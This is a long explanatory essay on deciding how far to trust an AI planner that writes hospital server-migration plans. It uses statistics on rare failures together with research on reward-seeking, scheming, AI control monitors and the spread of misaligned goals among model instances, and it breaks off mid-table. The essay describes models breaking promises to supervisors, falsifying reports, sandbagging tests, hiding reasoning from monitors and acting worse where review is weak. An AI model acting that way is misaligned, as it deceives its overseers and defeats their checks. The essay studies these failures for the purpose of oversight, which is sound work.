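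Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, when they tried to measure whether models follow their graders or the people they are meant to serve. In early experiments, they changed a model's belief about one party at a time. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The model's behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the new belief was about, so the researchers couldn't tell whom it was trying to please.

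Their solution was to set two parties against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. They then measured:

gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of the style when users want it and the grader doesn't)

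A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. Serving users can no longer explain why a model uses the grader's style, because the model has learned that users want the opposite. The subtraction also removes the effect of any existing habit, so a model that uses the style 90% of the time whatever anyone wants has a gap of zero. For their main results, the researchers used an odds-based version of this measure, which is less distorted when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

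They tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in most cases it identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers thought its training had been too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

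| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was honest in 91% of runs when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and a reviewer who saw only those runs would have thought it trustworthy. The gap also grew during training on a second task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. But the evidence comes from one training run of an older model and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of context they tested, because a model may pursue its grader's approval in coding work but not in ordinary conversation.

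The hospital could try a simple version with a harmless feature, such as whether the plan lists its steps by hour or by server. Half the runs would state that the checking software favors one layout and staff prefer the other, and half would state the reverse. But a capable planner may second-guess such instructions. When Højmark and colleagues stated preferences in the prompt, one model called the grader's preference a trap, and another chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. They therefore instilled the beliefs through fine-tuning, which is easier for a developer than for a hospital.

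### Looking for gates that nobody suspects

All these checks start from a feature that someone thought to vary. To find an unknown gate, the hospital has to try many contexts and hope that some of them contain it. If the gate appears in a share q of the test contexts and always produces a bad plan, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is:

chance of missing the gate = (1 − q)^n

If one context in a thousand triggers the gate, 1,000 tests will miss it 37% of the time. The hospital would need about 3,000 tests to lower that to 5%. If the gate produces a bad plan only 80% of the time when triggered, 1,000 tests will find no bad plan 45% of the time. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises any bad plan they see, so they have to check each plan against the full list of safeguards.

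The hospital can increase q by choosing its tests well. Say the reviewer lists ten features that might matter, each with two settings, such as deadline or no deadline. If the reviewer picks every setting at random for each version of a job, any particular combination of three settings appears in about one version out of eight, and 35 versions have less than a 1% chance of missing a failure that requires that combination. The usual approach is to start from a routine job and change one feature at a time. This takes eleven versions, but none of them will reveal a planner that fails only when there is a deadline and the request also uses a code template. When a version produces a bad plan, the reviewer can change its features back one by one to find which ones caused it.

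Random combinations help only with features on the list. If nobody thought of a phrase from the planner's training data, its q is zero no matter how many versions the hospital tries. Drawing test contexts from past jobs partly solves this, because a gate that those tests miss is probably rare in the hospital's work too. But a rare context can be the most dangerous one, as the deadline weekend is.

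A guided search can find more failures than random sampling. In the chess tests by Fluri and colleagues, a program that kept modifying the positions with the largest inconsistencies found up to nine times as many severe failures as random search. Access to a model's internal activity also helped. In a test on human rights cases, rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

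A more ambitious goal is a method that takes any context in which a model behaves well and produces a related one in which it behaves badly. The hope is that a model that withholds bad behaviour in one context still carries some trace of the context that would trigger it. The reviewer could easily confirm success by running the planner on the new context and inspecting the plan. One proposal is to look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany bad behaviour, then search for ordinary text that produces them. The early proposals were not yet working methods.

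Such a search could also succeed too easily. A determined searcher with enough freedom to choose the input can make almost any language model produce almost anything, so finding a string of gibberish that yields a bad migration plan reveals little about the planner's dispositions. The hospital would want to restrict the search to contexts that could plausibly arise in its work. That restriction is hard to define precisely, but it would still allow the forgotten sentence about invented patients.

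### Do altered jobs predict real ones?

Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An extraversion questionnaire, for example, is valid only if people who score high on it also act extraverted.

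They point to four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent. The inputs differ. In their example, a test tells a model outright that its company will replace it tomorrow, while a working agent would have to notice this in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The outputs also differ, because a questionnaire offers a few fixed options while an agent builds its own sequence of actions. An agent also gets feedback over many steps. Finally, the software around an agent supplies memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the model processes the situation. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, though they concede that this evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

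The objection is strong if the hospital asks its planner, "Would you skip a trial restore to meet a deadline?" It is much weaker if the hospital gives the planner the whole altered job, with the usual tools and documents, and compares the plans it writes. The hospital then has the plans themselves to review and doesn't need to infer them from an answer about a hypothetical case. The objection still applies to execution, because an agent may depart from the plan when a step fails.

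Even a complete job can look staged, and a planner that suspects a test may behave better than usual. If it suspects a test in both versions of a job, it may write sound plans for both, and the comparison won't reveal that its trustworthiness depends on context.

The planner may also respond differently to two versions because one makes it more suspicious that it is being tested, rather than because of the feature the reviewer changed. For example, a version that names an unfamiliar reviewer may look more artificial than the original. If the planner writes out its reasoning, the reviewer can compare how often it mentions being tested in each version. A large difference in those rates would make it hard to interpret a comparison of the plans.

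The best protection is to base the checks on real work. When a job with a real deadline arrives, the hospital can request one plan with the true date and another that says the lease has been extended, so that only the second context contains anything false. To check harmless features, it doesn't need to invent anything. If two specialists are both available to review migrations, staff can toss a coin to decide whose name goes on each job and record which safeguards the planner included. Every job in that record is real, and someone checks every plan before the hospital uses it. This takes longer than running a batch of tests, and the hospital can't use it to learn how the planner would handle a deadline the hospital has never faced.

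## Granting trust one context at a time

A record of checked plans helps the hospital only if staff know which later plans it covers. Most philosophers who study trust would call the question "Can we trust the planner?" incomplete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* notes that people rarely trust each other completely. It quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who wrote that trust generally has three parts: "A trusts B to do X". Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) had proposed a similar form, in which A trusts B with some valued thing. Her example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents trusted him only with the child. Likewise, a hospital that trusts its planner to schedule a server move has not trusted it to change who can read patient records. If the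 plan includes such a step, the planner's good record in scheduling doesn't justify trusting it with that change.

A grant of trust needs to specify the conditions as well as the task, because the planner may write the same kind of plan well on an ordinary day and badly under a deadline. *Trust within Limits* (2018) argues that the basic form of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D". For the hospital, a domain would be a task and its conditions, such as moving servers when the date is flexible.

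Some philosophers think trust in a whole person is more basic than trust in someone to do a particular task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes two of their arguments. An infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, and hardly anyone would explain love as love for some particular service. Neither argument helps the hospital much, because the hospital knows the planner only through its plans.

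Trust in this setting determines how deeply a reviewer examines a plan. Many philosophers mean more than this by the word. Baier distinguishes trust, which depends on another's good will, from reliance on their habits, as when Kant's neighbours set their day by his routine. The hospital's attitude to its planner is closer to that kind of reliance. On many accounts, people who monitor someone closely enough no longer trust them, but precautions can be compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. Similarly, the hospital can review routine plans lightly and still keep the old servers for another week.

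### The rule of three

If a planner writes a bad plan with probability r, the chance that n independent plans are all clean is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who haven't yet had a serious complication themselves. They recommend it for more than 30 cases, and the exact formula is better for fewer.

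Suppose hospital staff have thoroughly checked 320 plans and found no faults:

| Record | Clean plans | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs | 300 | 1% |
| Jobs with a deadline | 20 | 14% |
| All jobs pooled | 320 | 0.9% |

The pooled bound is the lowest, but it is the least useful for a deadline weekend. It holds only for later jobs that come in the same proportions, and the only job that weekend has a deadline. A planner that failed on 10% of deadline jobs and never on routine ones would have an average failure rate of only 0.6% across this mix of jobs, well below the pooled bound. It would also have about a 12% chance of writing 20 clean deadline plans in a row.

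The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Five draft plans for the same server move are not five independent cases, because anything unusual about that move affects all of them.

"Clean" here has to mean that a thorough examination found no fault. If the review misses a share m of bad plans, the bound becomes roughly 3 / (n × (1 − m)). If it misses 80% of them, 300 apparently clean plans are equivalent to only 60, and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If hurried staff miss 90% of bad deadline plans, the 20 clean results put no limit on the failure rate, because even a planner that wrote only bad plans would pass all 20 reviews about 12% of the time.

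A flawed plan can still turn out well. For example, a migration usually succeeds even when the plan skips the trial restore. If the reviewer adds the missing step before approving the plan, the record should still show the original plan as bad, because the planner left the step out.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on an error rate, which is different from a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how confusing the two can mislead people who are trying to be careful. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the bound as the test's false-alarm rate looked cautious, but it made the disorder seem less likely, giving a 1.8% chance that she had it, compared with 5.3% using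 the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

The hospital could make the same mistake with checking software that has never flagged a sound plan in 300 reviews. If staff assume it raises false alarms 1% of the time, they may not take its first alarm seriously enough.

### Choosing the categories

All these bounds depend on how the hospital sorts its jobs. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a deadline or a code template, define 1,024 kinds of job. The 320 plans can cover less than a third of these kinds, so most have no record.

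Broad categories give longer records but can hide a gate. If one routine job in 500 uses a code template that triggers failures, a run of 300 routine jobs has about a 55% chance of never including it, so the "routine" category may have no recorded failures despite containing the template. This is the same problem as searching for a gate that nobody suspects, and no way of sorting past jobs fully solves it.

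A reasonable compromise is to split a category of jobs only when there is a reason to, such as when altered versions of a job have produced different plans, when review is weaker for one kind of job, or when a fault in one kind would do much more damage. Staff also have to be able to tell the two kinds apart before they read the plan.

The hospital should set the categories before the results come in. Otherwise, a reviewer can protect the planner's good record by putting each failure in its own category. For example, if the planner writes a bad plan on a rainy Tuesday, the reviewer could create a category for rainy Tuesdays so that the failure doesn't count against any other category.

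### Borrowing evidence from other contexts

When the hospital judges a deadline plan, it can give its 300 routine plans partial weight instead of ignoring them or counting them in full. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

A case study by Stan, a statistical software project, explains the idea with the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. Complete pooling assumes that all the players have the same chance of a hit, about 27%. With no pooling, each player's estimate uses only his own 45 at-bats. Partial pooling starts from a player's own figure and moves it part of the way towards the average. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 at-bats and 35% of the rest that season, while Max Alvis went from 16% to 20%, so both moved towards the average without reaching it.

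Suppose the hospital's staff judge that ten routine plans are about as informative about deadline jobs as one deadline plan. The 300 routine plans then count as 30 deadline plans. With the 20 real deadline plans, the total is 50, and the bound is 3/50, or 6%. That lies between the 14% from the deadline record alone and the 0.9% from pooling all 320 plans. Winkler and colleagues similarly treat prior knowledge about a risk as equivalent to a number of cases already seen.

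The difficult part is the exchange rate of ten to one. As Stan explains, the more the groups differ, the less each should borrow from the others. A standard formula from insurance statistics gives the number of cases worth borrowing:

borrowed cases = average of r(c) × (1 − r(c)) ÷ variance of r(c) across contexts

In the example of 1,000 contexts, ten of them gated, this is 0.00259 ÷ 0.00632, or about 0.4. The hospital's record in the other contexts, however long, would count for less than half as much as a single plan written in the context at hand. But a hospital that has seen only clean plans can't use this formula, because it has no variation to measure. Its exchange rate is a judgement, so staff should treat the 6% as a judgement too.

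When a planner's behavior differs this sharply between contexts, however, even a short record from the right context is very informative. Twenty deadline plans that all include the trial restore almost rule out the possibility that the planner omits it from most deadline plans, though it could still omit it from a small share of them.

### How far one failure should count elsewhere

A bad plan written under a deadline should also lower trust in the planner in other contexts, especially those with short records, but it should hardly affect trust in a context with a long record. Suppose the planner has produced 300 routine plans without a failure. If it failed on 5% of routine jobs, the chance of such a record would be about one in five million, so a single bad deadline plan is no reason to suspect it of failing that often in routine work.

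In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), Jason D'Cruz argues that trust between people is easily limited to a narrow domain, while distrust tends to spread. Someone who doubts a friend's skill at wiring a house may still trust him with the plumbing. But if the friend offered to do the wiring, he may not know the limits of his own competence, which is a reason to doubt his other offers. Distrust spreads most widely when it concerns the person's goodwill, because someone who doesn't care whether you come to harm is a risk in nearly everything.

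A reviewer can draw similar distinctions without deciding whether a planner has a will. If a plan leaves out the trial restore and notes the omission, staff learn mainly how the planner handles deadlines. If the plan's summary lists the backup as complete, staff learn that the planner's summaries can mislead, which affects trust in every context because they rely on summaries in all of them. The damage to trust is greatest if the planner's reasoning shows that it dropped the step because it expected nobody to look, since the 300 routine plans may then show only how it behaves when it expects a check.

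### A rule for setting the depth of review

The record, the resampled plans, the altered versions and the stakes can all enter one decision. For each depth of review, the reviewer adds up:

expected cost = staff time + failure rate × miss rate × damage

and chooses the depth with the lowest total. The failure rate starts at the bound from the record in that context, including any borrowed cases. If resampled plans disagree about a consequential step, the reviewer replaces that bound with the share of plans that contain the fault, provided it is higher. They do the same if altered versions show that something irrelevant has removed a safeguard.

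These tests can only raise the failure rate, never lower it, because plans that agree may all share the same fault.

Here are some invented figures for the hospital:

| Depth | What staff do | Staff hours | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Check ten of the forty safeguards, picked at random | 0.5 | 75% |
| Full | Check all forty | 3 | 10% |
| Deep | Check all forty, have a colleague read the steps without the planner's explanation, and run the trial restore themselves | 10 | 1% |

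Suppose that a bad plan has a 1% chance of destroying records that would take 40,000 hours to reconstruct. The average damage from carrying out a bad plan is then 400 hours, and the expected costs in staff hours are:

| Failure rate | Light | Full | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (all 320 plans pooled) | 3.2 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 6% (deadline plans plus borrowed cases) | 18.5 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 14% (deadline plans only) | 42.5 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
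| 60% | 180.5 | 27.0 | 12.4 |

If staff pooled the two records, they would check ten safeguards on a deadline plan. If they kept the deadline record separate, they would check all forty, whether or not they borrowed from the routine record. The dubious ten-to-one exchange rate therefore doesn't affect this decision.

The rule uses an upper bound where it should use a best estimate, a practice that Winkler and colleagues criticise. Here it errs towards more review. Light review is the best option only when the failure rate is below about 1%. Twenty clean plans might justify a best estimate that low if staff also had strong independent reasons to expect good deadline plans.

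Some damage can't be measured in staff hours. If lost records could harm patients, the hospital can set a minimum depth of review for any plan that wipes a server, and keep to it even when the calculation favors a shallower review.

### One deadline plan from start to finish

On Wednesday, the hospital asks for a plan to move its patient records before the server-room lease ends on Sunday at midnight. The reviewer first reads the instructions and deletes a leftover sentence that describes the servers as a simulation. The job belongs in the deadline category, where the record and the borrowed cases give a bound of 6%, so the plan needs a full review.

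Before reading any explanations, the reviewer samples five plans and compares their steps. Two include the trial restore, and three leave it out but still list the backup as complete. Under the rule, this raises the failure rate for the job to 60%, so the reviewer does a deep review.

The result also doesn't fit the planner's record, because a planner that failed 60% of the time would almost never have written 20 clean deadline plans. Something about this job must be different. When staff look back, they find that the earlier deadlines were dates a manager had asked for and could have moved, whereas nobody can move the end of the lease.

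To test that explanation, the reviewer changes every mention of the lease to say that it has been extended by a month, then asks for five more plans. All five include the trial restore. If the fixed date made no difference, all three omissions among the ten plans would still fall in the fixed-date group about one time in twelve, so this isn't proof that the date caused them. Even if it did, the deadline wouldn't justify them, because the weekend has room for a trial restore.

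The reviewer now takes one of the two fixed-date plans that include the trial restore and checks it against all forty safeguards. The plan allows forty minutes to compare a sample of the records, which should take six hours, so the reviewer corrects the schedule. A colleague who has seen only the plan's steps finds no other errors. Staff approve the plan on Thursday. On Friday evening, they run the trial restore themselves, and they block the planner's tools from wiping the old servers until someone signs off on the comparison.

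The hospital had decided in advance that the first plan drawn for each job would count towards the record. The first plan for this job was one of the three without a trial restore, so the hospital recorded a failure, even though the migration went well.

Staff then split the deadline category into dates that can move and dates that can't. Splitting a category after a failure is normally suspect, but the altered versions provided a reason other than the wish to keep a clean record. Staff should still confirm the split on rehearsed jobs. The 20 clean cases still count for plans with movable dates. Routine jobs stay on light review, except that staff no longer accept a summary's claim that a backup is complete, a change that applies in every context.

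### A context with no record

Suppose the next job is to rebuild the hospital's systems after a ransomware attack, and the planner has never planned that kind of recovery. With no past cases, the rule of three gives no bound on the planner's failure rate. D'Cruz points out that a lack of trust isn't the same as distrust, since there is also an agnostic state of waiting to see. The hospital is in that state, but it still has to approve or reject a plan.

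For a new context, the failure rate from the worst known context is a safer starting point than the planner's average, which would be of little use if contexts differ as sharply as in the example of 1,000. Here the worst rate is the 60% for fixed dates, which leads to a deep review. Staff can then build a record from rehearsals or from old incidents whose details they have kept. Five clean plans would make a strong gate unlikely, and about 60 would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 5%.

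Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car before he has earned their trust, partly in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The hospital has no similar reason to review its planner's work lightly, because the planner starts each job afresh and learns nothing from a light review unless the developer later trains it on the results.

Some contexts will never have much of a record. If the hospital has a job with a fixed date twice a year, collecting 60 cases from real jobs alone would take 30 years. The planner's plans for such jobs will always need deep review.

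### When a record goes out of date

So far the planner's behaviour in each context has stayed the same over time, but a new version of the model could behave differently. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, treated the good record of earlier Claude models as some evidence about the new one, but gave it less weight than in previous reports because the jump in capability was larger. A hospital that receives a new version of its planner could likewise count the old version's record but give it less weight.

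A model's record can also go out of date even if its version hasn't changed. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model may start with largely benign motives and become dangerous during use. A rare context, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, might bring out a misaligned goal that no test had triggered. One running copy of the model could then pass the goal on to others, by accident or on purpose, through shared code or the internet, or by tampering with memory files, instructions or the servers that run the model.

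Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers this the most plausible near-term route to a consistently adversarial model, though still quite unlikely with the models it was writing about. One reason is that long-term goals tend to spread, because an instance with such a goal benefits from having others work towards it. Another is that the model doesn't have to fool its testers, since they can't find misalignment that is absent until a rare context arises. Redwood cites a real case of a trait spreading, when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. That case was conspicuous, so it is better evidence that traits can spread than that dangerous goals would spread unnoticed.

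The hospital could have a more mundane version of the problem if the planner saves each approved plan in a shared folder and consults the folder before writing the next one. Suppose a deadline plan without a trial restore passes review, and the planner copies its structure into routine jobs. The failure rates r(c) are unchanged, but the routine context now contains a bad example, and the 300 clean plans came from a context without one.

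Anthropic's risk report contrasts context-dependent misalignment with coherent misalignment, where the model acts as one consistently misaligned agent. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier to find. A model that is misaligned only in a narrow set of contexts may behave safely in nearly every test, even a hostile one, so Anthropic relied more on monitoring internal use to look for those contexts. It thought the remaining risk came from new kinds of internal use, where the model had no track record.

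The report gave several reasons to think misalignment was unlikely to spread far among copies of Mythos Preview. The instances communicated mostly through code, internal messages and other text, which monitoring software or employees would read. The model showed no sign of encoding its reasoning during training, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors can't decode. Someone would probably notice an unusual message that reached hundreds of instances over a few days. A first attempt would probably fail to spread widely or would cause easily detected misbehaviour. Messages could also travel over the internet, where monitoring is weaker, but few outside customers had access to the model. Planning a way around Anthropic's safeguards also seemed to require more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed. The report rated the overall risk from the model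 as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Redwood Research largely agreed with this analysis and noted that risk documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta didn't discuss such spread. But it complained that Anthropic's later sections, which add up the overall risk, never referred to the analysis. It also expected the argument based on models' limited skill to fail soon. A developer might then point to earlier deployments in which nothing spread, but those involved weaker models, and a misaligned instance might not try without a good opportunity.

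Anthropic's reasons applied to a model from April 2026, and the company has since released more capable ones. In its own September replays, one monitor flagged far less of Mythos 5's attack when it could read the model's reasoning, which casts some doubt on the monitoring. That monitor was judging an attack, not the spread of a goal, but a persuasive explanation could weaken both kinds of check.

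Redwood recommends continual auditing and tighter controls on what instances can do, and asks developers to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment. The hospital can do something similar on a small scale by starting each job from a fixed set of approved examples, without the planner's own notes. This removes one way for problems to spread and keeps new routine jobs comparable with the old ones. The hospital should also keep reviewing routine plans after the record looks good. If the planner began to leave the trial restore out of 20% of them, staff doing a light review would catch the first case after about 20 plans on average. By then they would have approved about three others, which they would have to go back and find.

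## Whether reviewers should still assume the worst

When the hospital reviews routine plans lightly and fixed-date plans deeply, it relies on knowing where its planner fails. Researchers in AI control try not to rely on that. *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, describes the field's aim as ensuring that AI systems couldn't take over the world even if they tried. When these researchers test safeguards, they treat a capable model they don't trust as if it were always trying to defeat them and were good at it. This worst-case assumption poorly describes a planner that writes hundreds of sound plans and fails only under particular conditions, but the argument for it doesn't depend on its accuracy.

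### The assumption and the reasons for it

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, set out the worst-case assumption in early 2025 in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. Under this assumption, the model consistently tries to subvert safety measures. It is very good at working out how, and can do so without leaving any readable reasoning. All its copies follow one coordinated strategy. It knows exactly which safeguards are in use and a good deal about the tasks it will receive, and it can misbehave at a precisely chosen rate, such as one task in 10,000.

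Control researchers assume the worst about what a model wants and knows, but they measure its skill at causing harm rather than assuming it is unlimited. They count how often a model that is trying to attack gets past the safeguards. In the hospital's case, staff would assume that the planner wants to leave out the trial restore and knows when reviewers are busiest. They would then test how often reviewers miss its best attempt to hide the omission.

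Shlegeris defends the assumption partly by arguing that each part of it could be true. A model may have read about an organisation in its training data, or its developer may have taught it about the organisation to make it work better there. It may also guess which safeguards people will choose. He thought that a clever person who knew some game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy against such safeguards in under an hour, so a capable model might too. Training against scheming could make matters worse by removing mainly the models that scheme badly.

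Shlegeris also argues that reviewers who can stop a planner that knows their methods and coordinates its copies can stop one that lacks these advantages. He compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The argument requires the testers to have found attacks at least as good as the planner's own. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) list this among the things a developer would have to show in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, and they knew of no reliable way to show it.

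The remaining reason to assume the worst is that milder assumptions are hard to test. Suppose the hospital wanted to relax its assumptions on the grounds that copies of its planner can't coordinate with each other. If the model is hiding that ability, it may deliberately do badly when tested for it. A tester can train the model to do its best, but the training may teach it an ability it didn't have before. Testing whether a model can carry out one specified attack on one safeguard is easier. Shlegeris also feared that developers who could choose their own milder assumptions would run many weak experiments and report those that happened to look safe.

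### What Shlegeris concedes

Shlegeris didn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI lies in situations where all these assumptions hold. The first models capable of catastrophe may be too incompetent or incoherent to fit them. He thought it plausible that the first schemers would fall well short of the worst case, later ones would match it, and eventually some would be too powerful for this kind of control to work. He wanted research on the first group as well.

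He admits that the assumption sometimes gives a model implausible abilities. In one study he discusses, researchers needed a graphics processor and a complicated numerical method to find an attacker's best rate of misbehaviour. He calls it "basically absurd" to think a model could work this out in its head. They still assumed the attacker would misbehave at that rate, because he knew of no equally principled alternative.

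When he wrote, he thought about half of AI control research should make these assumptions, and he was less keen on them than he had been a year earlier. One attraction had been that they would let regulators hold companies to a clear safety standard, but he had come to doubt that companies would accept such a demanding one. He was also writing about catastrophes at AI companies. A hospital reviewer can use the same reasoning for a server move, but has to reconsider whether assuming the worst is worthwhile there.

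### How often the planner fails, and where

People who assume the worst about a planner may be pessimistic about how often it fails or about where it fails, and these assumptions lead to different numbers.

The chance that a job in context c ends with an approved bad plan is the failure rate times the miss rate, r(c) × m(c). The hospital averages this product across contexts to find the rate over all jobs.

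Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same places. For r and m, it is the average of (r(c) − average(r)) × (m(c) − average(m)). Multiplying out the brackets gives average(r·m), minus average(r)·average(m) twice, plus average(r)·average(m) once. Covariance is therefore average(r·m) − average(r)·average(m), and moving the last term to the other side gives:

average(r·m) = average(r)·average(m) + covariance(r, m)

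Suppose that review misses 10% of bad plans on average:

| Where the planner fails | average(r) | average(r)·average(m) | Covariance | Bad plans approved, per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In contexts unrelated to the quality of review | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Only where review catches nothing | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Everywhere, on every plan | 100% | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The 1% is an upper limit, because reviewers can't approve more bad plans than the planner writes. For example, the planner would reach this limit if reviewers missed every bad plan in 100 of 1,000 contexts and caught every one in the rest, and the planner always failed in ten of those 100 contexts and never failed anywhere else.

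If a planner has produced 300 routine plans that were thoroughly checked and found sound, it isn't failing everywhere. Reviewers would also soon notice a planner that did. If they have a 10% chance of missing each bad plan, independently of the others, they would miss three in a row only once in a thousand tries.

But the 1% is still possible when failure is context-gated. It even requires some variation between contexts, because if the planner failed at the same rate in all of them, r(c) would always equal its average and the covariance would be zero, however much review quality varied. In the earlier example, where reviewers missed 90% of bad plans in the ten gated contexts and 20% elsewhere, they approved about 7.4 bad plans per thousand jobs. The averages account for 1.9 of these and the covariance for the other 5.5.

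The worst case in AI control is also closer to the 1% than to the 10%. A model that knows the safeguards and carefully chooses how often to misbehave would do so where review is weak. The hospital therefore can't decide whether to drop the assumption from a good average record alone. It also needs some reason to believe that the covariance is small.

### Arguments for relaxing

Worst-case review takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the planner failed on 1% of routine jobs, the upper bound from its record. With the invented figures for the hospital, deep review would still take about 6.5 more staff hours per job than light review, after allowing for the damage it prevents. Over 300 routine jobs, that comes to almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

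Organisations also have limited patience for safety measures. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said he could list 40 things, none especially hard, that together would probably remove much of the problem. But he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies had the time or willingness to do. A demanding review of every plan could use up staff time that would have been enough for several easier measures.

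A defender of the assumption can reply that the sum treats bad plans as accidents, each with a 1% chance of destroying records that would take 40,000 hours to reconstruct. A planner intent on sabotage would leave out the trial restore when the backup was unreadable, making the loss close to certain. Full review is then worth the extra time over light review if staff think that more than about one plan in 10,000 is of this kind, and deep review is worth the extra time above about one in 500. Three hundred clean plans are too few to show that the chance is below one in 10,000. To justify light review, the hospital needs other grounds for thinking that sabotage is very unlikely, or a safeguard that limits the loss.

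Another objection is that assuming the worst makes useful checks look worthless. Redwood Research's essay gives three examples, which are having one copy of an untrusted model check another copy's work, looking for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and searching for bad behaviour before deployment. Shlegeris thought some such checks offered a lot of safety for the effort they take, and that it would be a shame not to use them. Resampling is another useful check, and it exposed the fault in the hospital's fixed-date plan. But a planner that coordinated all its copies would have left the trial restore out of all five drafts, so a test that assumes such a planner would show no benefit from resampling.

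This objection is a reason not to assume the worst when ranking safety measures, but a weaker reason not to do so when deciding how far to trust a clean result. The hospital's rule for the depth of review already reflects that distinction, since under it agreement between drafts never justifies a lighter review.

Test results also don't fit well with the assumption that a model is always trying to subvert its overseers. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported results for models up to mid-2025. More capable models schemed more on average, but the rates "vary wildly between different tasks and models". In several cases, a more capable model schemed significantly less than its predecessor on some tasks and significantly more on others. The released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often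 as an earlier version when both were simply given a goal, but there was no significant difference when they were told that nothing else mattered.

Hägele and colleagues link their results to the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. The theory suggests that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. If a planner's failures are scattered for this reason, they have no particular tendency to occur where review is weak. Balesni and colleagues add that if schemers are not especially consistent, the threat they pose is confined to particular deployments and is easier to deal with.

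These results support relaxing the worst-case assumption less than they first appear to. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scores mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to scheme, so a low score on a task might reflect a lack of either. The average score also rose with capability. Wide variation between tasks is also what allows the covariance to be large, and a threat confined to some tasks is easier to deal with only if the reviewer knows which tasks they are.

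### Arguments for keeping the assumption

The hospital didn't learn that fixed dates mattered until its planner had failed on one. Other conditions that make the planner fail may still be hidden in contexts with clean records, and a reviewer who relaxes in those contexts will be least likely to catch the failures there. Relaxing can therefore create some of the covariance between planner failures and reviewer misses that makes relaxing dangerous.

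The effect of one rare gate may be small, though. If one routine job in 500 uses a code template that makes the planner fail 80% of the time, light review, which misses 75% of bad plans, would approve a bad plan in about one routine job in 830. Full review would do so in about one in 6,250. If a bad plan causes 400 hours of damage on average, the stricter review would prevent about 25 minutes of expected damage per job but take two and a half hours. An undiscovered gate like this doesn't justify worst-case review of all routine work unless the damage is much greater or there are many such gates.

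A more serious worry is that some gates fall where review is weak even though no planner put them there. Novelty is a likely one. On an unfamiliar kind of job, the planner may carry over a habit from work where it made sense, while the reviewer has no approved plan for comparison and a list of safeguards written for other jobs. Suppose that a tenth of the hospital's jobs are new to it:

| | Share of jobs | Failure rate | Miss rate | Bad plans approved, per job |
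|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar jobs | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
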